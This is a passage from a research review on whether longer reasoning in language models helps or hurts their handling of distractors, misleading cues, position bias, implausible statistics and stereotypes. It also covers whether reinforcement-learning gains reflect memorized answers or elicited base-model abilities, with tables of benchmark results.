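The evidence that longer thinking does harm is strongest for Claude Opus 4, because its accuracy fell with both methods. The task without distractors is trivial, so almost all of the 10 to 20 points it lost probably reflect a larger reliance gap. R1's much larger fall is harder to interpret because it appeared only with ranking. Its longest answers may have been the ones in which a distractor had already misled it. The budgets may also not have produced thinking as long as R1's longest natural answers.

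Gema and colleagues note that o3 may have been steadier with numerical distractors partly because it wrote shorter chains of thought. In the Python results, o3's accuracy with short thinking was lower than Opus 4's and improved as it thought for longer, so it wasn't simply a more robust model.

The written reasoning shows how the mistakes can happen. Models often began with the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. They also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer thinking gives them more time to do so.

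#### Problems that look like famous ones

In another version of the test, Gema and colleagues used easy questions that resemble well-known puzzles, so the link to what the models learned in training is clearer. In one question, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of n people share a birthday, and the model must say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but the wording closely resembles the birthday paradox, a standard probability problem.

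Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate on these questions with larger budgets. They often identified the famous problem at the start of their reasoning and then applied the complicated solution that goes with it. When the researchers set the budgets, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most of all for o3. The researchers suggest that the extra text made the famous puzzle harder to recognize, so the models paid more attention to the actual question. If so, the errors came mainly from familiar phrasing that usually precedes a hard problem.

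#### Logic puzzles

The researchers also tested models on 200 logic puzzles that require working out which properties belong to each position in a grid. When they ranked answers by length, the longer answers from Opus 4, o3 and R1 were less accurate. As the reasoning budget increased, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and then recovered, while most changes in o3's accuracy were within the margin of error.

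The shortest answers worked through the clues systematically, while the longest tested many hypotheses and repeatedly doubted earlier deductions. A model would behave much the same way if it had made an early mistake and was trying to resolve a contradiction. The drop in accuracy from the shortest answers to the longest is therefore weak evidence that the extra thinking caused the errors.

The largest grid was the only size on which o3 clearly improved with a larger thinking budget, and also the only size without distracting clues. This is consistent with distractors doing more harm when the model thinks longer, but the largest puzzles are also the hardest, and longer thinking may help more on them for that reason alone.

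### Predicting grades from lifestyle

Gema and colleagues tested spurious features in more realistic data by asking models to predict students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. They used 500 students from a public dataset. Study time was the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to the real grades, while several other features had little or no correlation.

Without thinking, Opus 4 only slightly overweighted the weaker features. As its thinking budget grew, its predictions correlated less with study time and more with sleep and stress, and its errors increased. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini also got worse with larger budgets, but Qwen3-32B improved, and Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no clear trend. When the researchers set no budget and ranked answers by length, most trends were flat or unclear.

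Solved examples largely removed the problem. With 16 other students and their grades in the prompt, Opus 4's predictions tracked study time closely at every reasoning budget. All the models made smaller errors with examples than without them, and thinking longer usually stopped affecting the size of those errors.

When the prompt contains no example grades, it is reasonable to consider sleep and stress. Longer thinking may have led the models to build a more elaborate theory of what affects grades, with nothing to check it against. With examples, the models could check their predictions, but they may not have learned which features matter. Their reasoning shows that they looked for the most similar students among the examples and based their predictions on those students' grades.

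This differs from GSM-NoOp, where examples in the prompt mostly failed to help. The models there were smaller or older, and the examples showed either the same problem solved without the extra statement or a different problem solved while ignoring its own irrelevant statement. Neither kind gave the model a similar case whose answer it could reuse.

### Tests on which longer thinking did no harm

The models that Gema and colleagues tested stayed highly accurate on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K and GSM-IC, even when they thought longer. Each problem in GSM-IC, which Shi and colleagues created, contains one irrelevant sentence, so a distractor alone is not enough to make longer thinking harmful.

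Ceiling effects may explain part of this result, since school maths is easy for these models. Contamination is also possible, because GSM-IC had been public since 2023. But the counting questions are even easier, and Opus 4 still failed on some of them. The distractors in those questions probably do more to suggest that a complicated calculation is needed. GSM-IC problems do need several steps of arithmetic, so the model has useful work to do while it thinks.

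Gema and colleagues also ran tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, on which larger models had done worse, and found that accuracy fell very little as models thought for longer. They conclude that size and thinking length lead to different kinds of failure. Many of the prize tasks can lead a model to repeat something it memorized or continue a pattern, and larger models memorize text and learn patterns more readily. With time to think, a model can restate the instruction and check its answer against it. The counting questions don't prompt these errors in quick answers, but they contain material that a model can spend a long time analysing.

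That explanation is plausible but not certain. The models in this test were large and had all received reasoning training, while the prize results came mostly from older models without it. On some of the prize tasks, performance fell at medium model sizes but had already recovered in the largest PaLM model. A modern reasoning model might do well on these tasks however long it thinks, in which case the lack of a decline would be weak evidence about the effect of thinking.

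The results show that a test on which larger models do worse can't replace a test of long thinking, or vice versa. They also complicate the comparison between reasoning training and scale, because the outcome may depend on the token budget. For example, a reasoning model with a budget of 1,000 tokens might beat a larger ordinary model on questions with distractors. With 10,000 tokens, it might lose that advantage on counting questions but keep it on arithmetic. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the budgets at which accuracy fell may not apply to current models.

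### Distractors in documents and conversations

People often give a model far more text than it needs, including search results and earlier conversations. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark, NoisyBench, to test how models handle this. It uses the same 11 tests as their training experiments with distractors, which showed an advantage for reinforcement learning. Each of its 2,766 questions appears without a distractor, with a random document, with a random conversation and with a misleading passage. The researchers removed questions whose distractor might help the model answer.

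The table shows how much of its original score each model lost. The first three columns of losses use the harmonic mean of the 11 results, as Lee and colleagues do. The last column, which shows losses from misleading passages, uses an ordinary average.

| Model | Score without distractor | Loss, random document | Loss, random conversation | Loss, misleading passage | Same, ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
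| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 9.0% | 19.6% | 38.3% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 25.3% | 17.9% | 34.2% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 15.1% | 23.8% | 30.3% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 15.2% | 16.1% | 40.5% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 22.6% | 20.4% | 43.9% | 36% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 64.2% | 29.2% | 80.6% | 45% |

Every model lost accuracy with every kind of distractor. The largest loss was 80.6%, due in large part to one tool-use test on which R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. With an ordinary average, that loss is 45%, which is still severe. The two Qwen3 models scored almost the same without distractors, and misleading passages lowered their ordinary averages by the same percentage, although one model has more than seven times as many parameters. The larger model is a mixture of experts, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

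Losses also varied between tasks. Misleading passages cut Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84.0% to 33.0% on a test that requires combining facts from several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition maths. A passage that resembles the question can look like evidence when the model has to find the answer in documents, while a maths problem contains everything needed to solve it. Yet gpt-oss-120b lost less than five points on the same document test, so the task was not the only factor.

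In tests by Lee and colleagues, misleading passages lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on a test of social bias from 94.0% to 60.5%. Random documents lowered it only to 90.0%, and random conversations to 84.0%. Lee and colleagues argue that even random text can undermine a model's alignment, but they cite the fall to 60.5%, which came from the misleading passages.

The researchers also gave reasoning models tools, such as a search function and a calculator, and let them work in several steps. This setup improved results on clean questions, but when distractors were present, the models did worse than they did without tools. The researchers suggest that an early error carries over into later steps and leads to searches that bring in more irrelevant text.

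Accuracy declined as models wrote more reasoning on problems with distractors. Models also paid disproportionate attention to the distractors, especially when they answered wrongly. These findings fit the results for Opus 4, but it is unclear whether longer reasoning causes the errors. Gema and colleagues found that adding distractors made chains of thought longer, so a distractor can cause both longer reasoning and a wrong answer.

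#### Prompts and rewards as remedies

Rewriting the prompt did not reliably help. It lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 35.7 to 34.8 with random documents. It raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 6.3 to 14.4 with misleading passages but lowered it from 23.0 to 16.7 with random conversations.

The most successful remedy was the reward that gives credit for identifying useful information as well as for the right answer. Models trained with it filtered out distractors more often in their chains of thought. Lee and colleagues report that, with random documents, Qwen3-4B scored 55.5 with this reward and 38.1 with one based on answers alone. But the 11 results they list for that model have a harmonic mean of only 44.6, so the gain is smaller than the published average suggests. Most of the remaining gain comes from one reasoning test, on which accuracy rose from 15.9% to 33.4%.

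### The position of an option or document

A model may also favour an option because of its place in a list, or overlook a document because it is in the middle of a long prompt. This is called position bias. Since position doesn't affect which answer is right, measuring this bias is another way to test whether thinking helps a model ignore an irrelevant feature.

The results conflict. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions than other models when answering questions from several documents, and concluded that using more tokens for reasoning effectively reduces position bias. However, comparing different models doesn't isolate the effect of using more tokens, and a model that is more accurate overall has less room to vary between positions.

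*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) compared the same four small models with and without a chain of thought. It estimated a position-bias coefficient, where zero means no preference and the sign gives the direction.

| Model | Without chain of thought | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 | 2.134 |
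| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The bias grew in three models, and in Qwen3 it reversed direction and became larger. A chain of thought also generally made the models' choices more consistent, so the larger coefficients may partly reflect this general increase in consistency. This comparison is between answers with and without written reasoning, so it does not test whether a long chain of thought is worse than a short one.

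*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the amount of reasoning in models that grade texts against a list of possible scores. On one dataset, a statistical measure of gpt-oss-20b's position bias fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium effort, then rose to 58 at high effort. Comparing only low and high effort would have shown the improvement but missed the later rise.

A wider test of biases known from human psychology found no clear benefit from reasoning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with related models that did not think before answering. Over 30 test items, the reasoning models' bias was 0.031 higher on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so the study can't rule out a small benefit or a somewhat larger harm.

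One possible reason for such mixed results is that thinking strengthens whichever answer a model already leans towards. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) tracked the difference between a model's predictions on paired versions of a question as it reasoned. When the final answers differed, a biased step had appeared partway through and the difference then grew, whereas it stayed near zero when the answers agreed. In some of the pairs that agreed, the model would have given different answers without thinking, so thinking had removed a bias.

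The grouping itself produces some of this pattern, because a pair that ends in disagreement must have a large difference by the end. A stronger test would insert or delete the biased step midway through the same chain of thought and let the model continue, which would show how much the later reasoning depends on that step.

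## Judgement tasks outside mathematics

RLVR needs questions whose answers a program can check, so it suits maths and code best. A program can't easily check the answers to many everyday questions, such as whether to walk somewhere or which of several conflicting reports to believe. Reasoning training might teach a model not to rely on an obvious cue in these cases too, or it might only help with problems like those in the training data.

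Where possible, this section compares the same model with thinking on and off. One study also tests a model at successive stages of training, which shows the effect of the training itself.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question about washing a car spread on social media. The car wash is 50 metres away, and the model must choose between walking and driving. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. A short distance is usually a good reason to walk, so the models probably relied on a correlation that holds for most such questions but not this one.

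Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built the Heuristic Override Benchmark from questions of this type. Each question has a misleading cue and an unstated constraint that rules out the option the cue suggests. The cues are of four kinds: a place is near, a method is quick, an option is cheap, or a name sounds right for the job. The researchers tested 14 models on 142 such questions, asking each question ten times.

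| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Accuracy was also lower when the cue was stronger. In 19 scenarios that came in three versions, it averaged 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash 50 metres from the front door, and 84.3% with a weak one, such as a car wash two miles away.

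Larger models did not consistently score higher. On presence questions, scores fell from 41.7% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to 31.7% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, but rose from 42.8% for Qwen3 at 14 billion parameters to 54.4% at 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 57.8%, slightly below the average. The researchers did not run any model with thinking both on and off, so the results can't show how thinking affects scores.

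#### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model could also score well on these questions by always recommending the car, just as a model that always answers "entailment" gets half of HANS right. Li and colleagues therefore wrote a second test, CORE-100, with 100 pairs of nearly identical questions. One pair differs only in the object, which is a couch too heavy to carry in one version and a lamp in the other. A model should choose the more demanding option for the couch and the easier one for the lamp. Its selectivity is how much more often it chooses the demanding option in the version that requires it than in the other version.

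| Model | Demanding option, constraint present | Demanding option, constraint absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, but it applied constraints that weren't there. GPT-5.4 made that error more often, yet it chose the demanding option in only 47% of its answers to presence questions. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed.

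Telling four of the models to think step by step changed their selectivity by about 0.01 at most. This is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models ran with their default reasoning settings and R1 already reasons before it answers. Another prompt, which told models to imagine that the most important object or place was unavailable, reduced R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because R1 then chose the demanding option far more often when nothing required it.

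Li and colleagues also compared the probabilities that seven open models assigned to "walk" and "drive" as the first word of the answer, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car would favour "drive" for a car wash at every distance. But the preference for "walk" weakened with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. Needing the car lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount across distances.

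Only gpt-oss-120b scored driving above walking for a trip to a car wash 100 metres away. Needing the car lowered its score for walking by 2.5 on a log-odds scale, compared with 10.1 for Qwen3-4B, which still scored walking higher. gpt-oss-120b got the question right because it had little initial bias towards walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, not because it was more sensitive to the constraint. Thinking might still change the models' initial biases, but this test would not detect that change.

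### Testing a guess

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) compares the same model weights with thinking on and off. It adapts an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960, in which participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sets of three numbers and being told whether each one fitted.

In Wason's study, people proposed sets of three numbers to discover a rule, which was any three increasing numbers. If someone guessed "even numbers going up by two", a "yes" to 8, 10, 12 would not test that guess against other rules that also fit, but a "yes" to 1, 2, 3 would refute it. People who mostly propose sets that fit their guess show confirmation bias, and in the study they were less likely to get the rule right on their first announcement.

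The version for language models had 80 games of up to 45 rounds, with a guess and a test in every round. The table shows how often Qwen3 models found the rule and what share of their tests went against their current guess. A lower share means more confirmation bias. The shares are converted here from the paper's ratios.

| Model | Rule found, thinking off | Rule found, thinking on | Tests against the guess, thinking off | Tests against the guess, thinking on |
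|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

Thinking raised success at every model size. Jhaveri and colleagues conclude that the gains did not come from a reduction in confirmation bias, which by their measure increased.

Turning on thinking improved results about as much as moving up one model size. The 8B model with thinking did about as well as the 14B model without it, and the 14B model with thinking matched the 32B model without it. However, the models wrote about 1,000 tokens per turn with thinking, compared with about eight without it. With only 80 games, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

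#### How accuracy can rise without less bias

Success in this game depends on the quality of the guesses as well as on the tests. A game counts as a success if any of the guesses is right, and wrong guesses carry no penalty. Suppose, as a simplification, that every guess has the same independent chance q of being right. The chance of success over 45 rounds is then

1 − (1 − q)⁴⁵.

If thinking raises q from 1% to 2%, success rises from 36% to 60%, even if the model chooses its tests as before. The model may think of more plausible rules without getting better at looking for evidence against them. Similarly, in other tasks, a model that is better at arithmetic or recalls more facts will answer more questions correctly, even if a misleading cue affects its judgement as much as before.

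Some of the apparent increase in bias may arise because thinking would prevent accidental errors. A model that writes only eight tokens may break its own rule by mistake, for example by proposing 51 as a prime number, and that would count as a test against its guess. A test that fits the guess can also refute it when the real rule is narrower, but this is less of a problem here because Jhaveri and colleagues say that their rules were generally broad.

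Thinking did help models follow advice about how to test. One prompt told them to take the previous set of numbers and change one of its properties to the opposite. With thinking on, the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 41% to 61% and the share of tests against its guess from 12% to 35%. With thinking off, success rose only from 33% to 36%. Thinking did not lead the model to use this strategy without the prompt.

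The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on its own responses to this prompt, so that it would test the same way without the instruction. Success rose to about the level the prompt had produced. When the model retried maths problems it had got wrong, it eventually solved 60% of one competition set, compared with 33% before the training. A 32B model trained the same way improved too little on these problems to rule out chance.

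#### A different puzzle

The results were less consistent in a second game, based on a test of causal reasoning in children. The model has to work out which objects switch on a machine and by what rule. Thinking raised the success rate from 11% to 32% in Qwen3-8B and from 25% to 50% in Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 64% to 57% in Qwen3-32B. The share of tests against the model's guess rose in Qwen3-8B and fell in the other two.

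Reasoning training also had mixed effects. DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 70B found the rule in 35% of the number games, compared with 21% for Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B. In the machine game, it succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 78% for Meta's model, and a smaller share of its tests went against its guess. Training on a reasoning model's text evidently did not give it a better general method of investigation.

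### Statistics that cannot be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models check the evidence they receive. A model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, then gave its own. The topics were customer retention, the return on advertising and the prevalence of a disease. In the cases below, an analyst disagreed with the other three sources.

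The analyst's message came in several versions. One described a suitable method and gave plausible statistics. Another described the same method but gave impossible statistics, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for a retention rate of 75% estimated from 2,400 accounts. The standard error for such a sample is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.88 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%.

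When Pradhan and Goley showed models this message alone and asked for a statistical review, all six identified the problem at least 95% of the time. The errors in the other topics were harder to notice. Models rarely noticed an impossibly small p-value in the advertising data, although most models usually noticed an implausibly high correlation in the disease data.

To measure the analyst's influence in the full chat, the researchers used

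influence = (ŷ − c) / (a − c),

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's and c is the average of the others. An influence of 0 means the model sided with the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. The table shows the average over the three topics. The last two columns add a prompt that listed the statistical checks to make.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
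|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics were almost as persuasive as valid ones. With it, the difference in persuasiveness grew in all six models, from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus 4.5, for example. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the checklist produced only blanket scepticism, because the models that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. That conclusion is too harsh, given that the difference grew. The checklist is still an unrealistic remedy, because whoever writes it must know in advance which errors to look for.

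#### Thinking on and off

Four of the models could run with thinking on or off, and the main result was the same in both modes. Pradhan and Goley report that the influence of valid and impossible statistics differed by at most 0.03 in both. This doesn't quite match their other results, which give a difference of 0.08 for Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on. Either figure is small compared with the effect of describing a method and giving valid statistics, which made the analyst's influence about 0.5 higher than with a bare claim in Sonnet and Opus.

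Thinking increased that effect from 0.11 to 0.24 in Qwen3-32B and slightly in Sonnet and Opus, but not in Haiku. A sound method is a good reason to believe someone, so this is not a fault in itself. When the analyst described an advanced technique that didn't suit the task, the message had little more influence than a bare claim. The models could therefore distinguish suitable methods from unsuitable ones, but they did not check whether the numbers were consistent with the method described.

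The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned the problem. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of the retention cases and the faulty statistics in only about 2% of cases in each of the other topics. Even when it questioned the interval, it endorsed the analyst about half the time. In one case, OLMo suggested that the precision might be due to an error or to p-hacking (searching data for a significant result), then adopted the analyst's exact figure. Turpin and colleagues had found a different failure, in which explanations left out the cue behind an answer.

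#### One model through its training stages

OLMo's developers release versions from several stages of training, so Pradhan and Goley could also test the effect of reasoning training. The table shows how much more influence the analyst had with the suitable method than with the unsuitable one, and with valid statistics than with impossible ones.

| OLMo 3 stage | Suitable minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
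|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference training | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| RLVR, version 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| RLVR, version 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

RLVR made the model better at telling a suitable method from an unsuitable one, even though a program can't easily check that kind of judgement. The improvement on impossible statistics was reliably above zero, but only a tenth as large.

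Pradhan and Goley suggest that reasoning training teaches models to work from the numbers in a problem without checking them. In ordinary maths problems, the given numbers are nearly always right, so doubting them brings no reward. *AgentNoiseBench* gives a similar explanation for why strong reasoners struggle with noisy material. Training on problems with some false premises might help, but neither study tested this.

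### Stereotypes

Results for thinking are more favourable on some tests of social bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) used a word task based on the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link social groups with certain ideas. In one version, the model assigns words about careers and families to either Ben or Julia.

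The score is the share of career words assigned to Ben, plus the share of family words assigned to Julia, minus 1. A fully stereotyped response scores 1, an even split scores 0 and a fully reversed response scores −1. The researchers ran 15 such tests 50 times each, covering race, gender, religion and health.

| Comparison | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking off and on | 0.589 | 0.181 |
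| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off and on | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, direct answer and chain of thought | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Thinking cut Opus 4.1's score by 69%, but the small change in Gemini could easily be due to chance. The fall from GPT-4.1 to o3 is harder to interpret because they are different models. Llama 3.3 was not trained as a reasoning model.

Apsel and Jones had suspected that chain of thought might weaken learned associations of every kind, because earlier research had found that it made models worse at picking up statistical patterns in strings of letters. They tested this by repeating the task with words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative ones. "Restore", for example, often occurs near words such as "peace", and "cause" near words such as "damage". Reasoning did not significantly reduce these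 associations in any of the models.

The researchers suggest that thinking brings out values that developers taught the model, and that these values cover stereotypes but not how often words appear together. This would also explain the difference between Claude and Gemini, if their developers taught those values differently. Claude may instead have recognized that it was being tested for bias and divided the names evenly, which would give a score near zero without showing how it treats people in other tasks. Its written reasoning could help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not analyse it.

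Neither set of words has right answers, so these scores measure associations rather than a reliance gap. They suggest that thinking can help a model ignore a cue it has already learned to avoid, which is a weaker ability than noticing an unfamiliar one.

#### Training on reasoning about ordinary texts

In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) used questions that do have right answers, taken from BBQ, a test of social bias. Some BBQ passages make the answer clear, while others leave it open. For example, a passage might mention an older and a younger colleague without giving any clue about which one forgot a meeting. If asked who forgot, the model should answer that there isn't enough information to tell.

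The researchers had a DeepSeek reasoning model answer reading questions from SQuAD-v2, a general dataset. They then fine-tuned three ordinary models on the responses with correct answers, including the written reasoning. None of this material was chosen to teach fairness. The table averages their results for questions about age, religion and nationality.

| Model | Correct when the answer is open | Correct when the answer is clear |
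|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distilled by DeepSeek | 54% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reading questions | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral 7B | 9% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, trained on reading questions | 85% | 88% |
| Phi-4 14B | 14% | 74% |
| Phi-4 14B, trained on reading questions | 84% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, distilled by DeepSeek | 58% | 81% |

Reasoning training made far more difference here than size did. Phi-4 did no better than the smaller Llama when the answer was open, and DeepSeek's 14B model was only four points ahead of its 8B model. However, the range of sizes is narrow, and the 14B and 8B models come from different families.

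Reasoning may not be the only cause of the gains. SQuAD-v2 includes questions whose answers aren't in the passage, so the models also had practice in declining to answer, which BBQ's open questions require. To separate the two effects, Kabra and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the dataset's answers without reasoning. They report that this helped less, so practice in declining probably explains only part of the gain. But they filtered the reasoning examples for correctness, which may have changed the proportion of unanswerable questions.

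The scores also don't show how many of the original errors were stereotyped. When the passage leaves the answer open, naming either colleague counts as wrong, whether or not the choice fits a stereotype. A model that had simply been guessing instead of answering that it can't tell would also improve a great deal after this training.

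## Whether the gains come from reasoning

Reasoning training can raise a model's score without improving its reasoning, for example by giving it practice in declining to answer. Four other explanations could account for higher accuracy or smaller reliance gaps, and each leads to a prediction that researchers can test.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answers | Gains shrink on questions the model can't have seen | New questions, or old ones with changed numbers and a new answer |
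| Elicitation | The base model does as well with a small nudge or enough attempts | Fixed opening words, or many samples per question |
| New shortcuts | Behaviour depends on a cue from the training questions or reward | Remove the cue, or put it where it doesn't belong |
| Task-specific fitting | Gains are confined to questions like the training questions | An independently written test of the same skill |

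### Memorized answers

Suspicion that models had memorized answers grew in 2025, when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with spurious rewards. Some rewards were random, some depended only on the answer's format, and some favoured wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores on standard maths benchmarks still rose significantly. Random rewards give right and wrong responses the same average advantage in GRPO, so they can't teach a model which answers are right. The models probably had the ability to give those answers already.

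Also in 2025, Wu and colleagues argued that Qwen2.5 had probably memorized the test questions during pretraining. If a model is shown only the first part of a question and can supply the missing words and the right answer, it has probably seen the question before. When Yan and colleagues tested four models this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B showed signs of memorization, while Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not.

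The large gains from spurious rewards did not appear on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues used as a benchmark free of leaked questions. Accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The researchers suggest that training had taught the model to present its solutions in the expected form.

They also tracked perplexity during training with incorrect rewards. On Math500, Qwen's perplexity fell for the correct answers but rose for the full text, while both rose in Llama and OLMo. One would expect Qwen's pattern if training strengthened a direct link between a question and a stored answer while making the model worse at predicting text in general.

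To locate that link, Yan and colleagues copied internal activations from the trained Qwen model into the base model, one layer at a time. Copying feed-forward activations restored many of the right answers up to layer 20, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. In Llama, copying restored very few. Scaling the activations of certain neurons in Qwen raised or lowered its scores on the contaminated questions.

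However, the researchers counted every question that went from wrong to right as leaked, which would have included any that the model had learned to solve. They also studied training with spurious rewards, so their results don't show how much of the gain from correct rewards is due to memory.

Memorization is a particular problem for distractor tests, because an irrelevant condition leaves the right answer unchanged. If GRPO made memorized Math500 answers easier for Qwen2.5-3B to retrieve, those answers would also be right on Math500-Noop. The gap Fu and colleagues measured could then shrink without the model learning to ignore irrelevant conditions. Changing the numbers so that each problem has a new answer would test this, as would a second training run with random rewards.

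Tolerance of wrong rewards also varies by subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most cases. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% replaced, while Llama models did worse once half the answers were wrong. Qwen models also did worse with half the answers wrong on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. Familiarity with a subject therefore seems to matter, but this can include general knowledge of the subject as well as memory of particular test questions.

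### Bringing out what the base model can do

A model may be able to solve a problem but rarely begin its answer in a way that leads to the solution. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, supplied the first two tokens of the answer and let the model continue, without changing its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, the two tokens were a full stop followed by a blank line, then "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, they were "Alright" and a comma.

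The opening raised Olmo's accuracy on Math500 from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% that a version trained by reinforcement learning reached. It raised Qwen's from 72% to 87%, about what Qwen reached after GRPO. Wang and colleagues found these openings without using correct answers. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems and chose the opening that produced the most agreement among the answers.

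Reinforcement learning made the same openings more common. The probability of the effective opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most in their first two tokens and largely agreed after that. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because some other openings made Olmo's answers about twice as long, yet it scored lower than with no fixed opening.

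The openings worked because of associations in the training data. "Okay" began 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in text that Olmo's developers used late in pretraining. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this text and retrained the model from the same checkpoint. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it scored 37.2% on Math500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. Neither word has any bearing on a maths problem, so the trigger for reasoning resembles a spurious correlation.

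Olmo had therefore been trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning began. Those solutions may have supplied much of the ability that the opening brought out, so although the results suggest that reinforcement learning added little, they don't suggest the same of training on reasoning in general.

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, not reliance on cues. Researchers could test the elicitation explanation for distractors by giving a base model the opening that works best for it and comparing its reliance gap with the trained model's. If the gaps were equal, reinforcement learning would mainly have made the model use a robust way of answering that it already had more often.

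#### Problems the base model does not solve

If post-training only brings out existing abilities, a base model given enough attempts should solve the same problems as the trained model. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models 224 attempts at each of 100 competition problems. Of these, 48 used the original wording, and the rest used paraphrases, translations and versions with different numbers. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was right.

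Both the base and trained Qwen3 models solved nearly all of the easier problems, which came from the AMC contest. Training mostly reduced the number of attempts they needed there. On the harder AIME problems, the trained models solved many that the base models never did.

| Model | Base model | After distillation by Li and colleagues | Alibaba's released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 77% | 90% |
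| Qwen3-8B | 55% | 83% | 90% |

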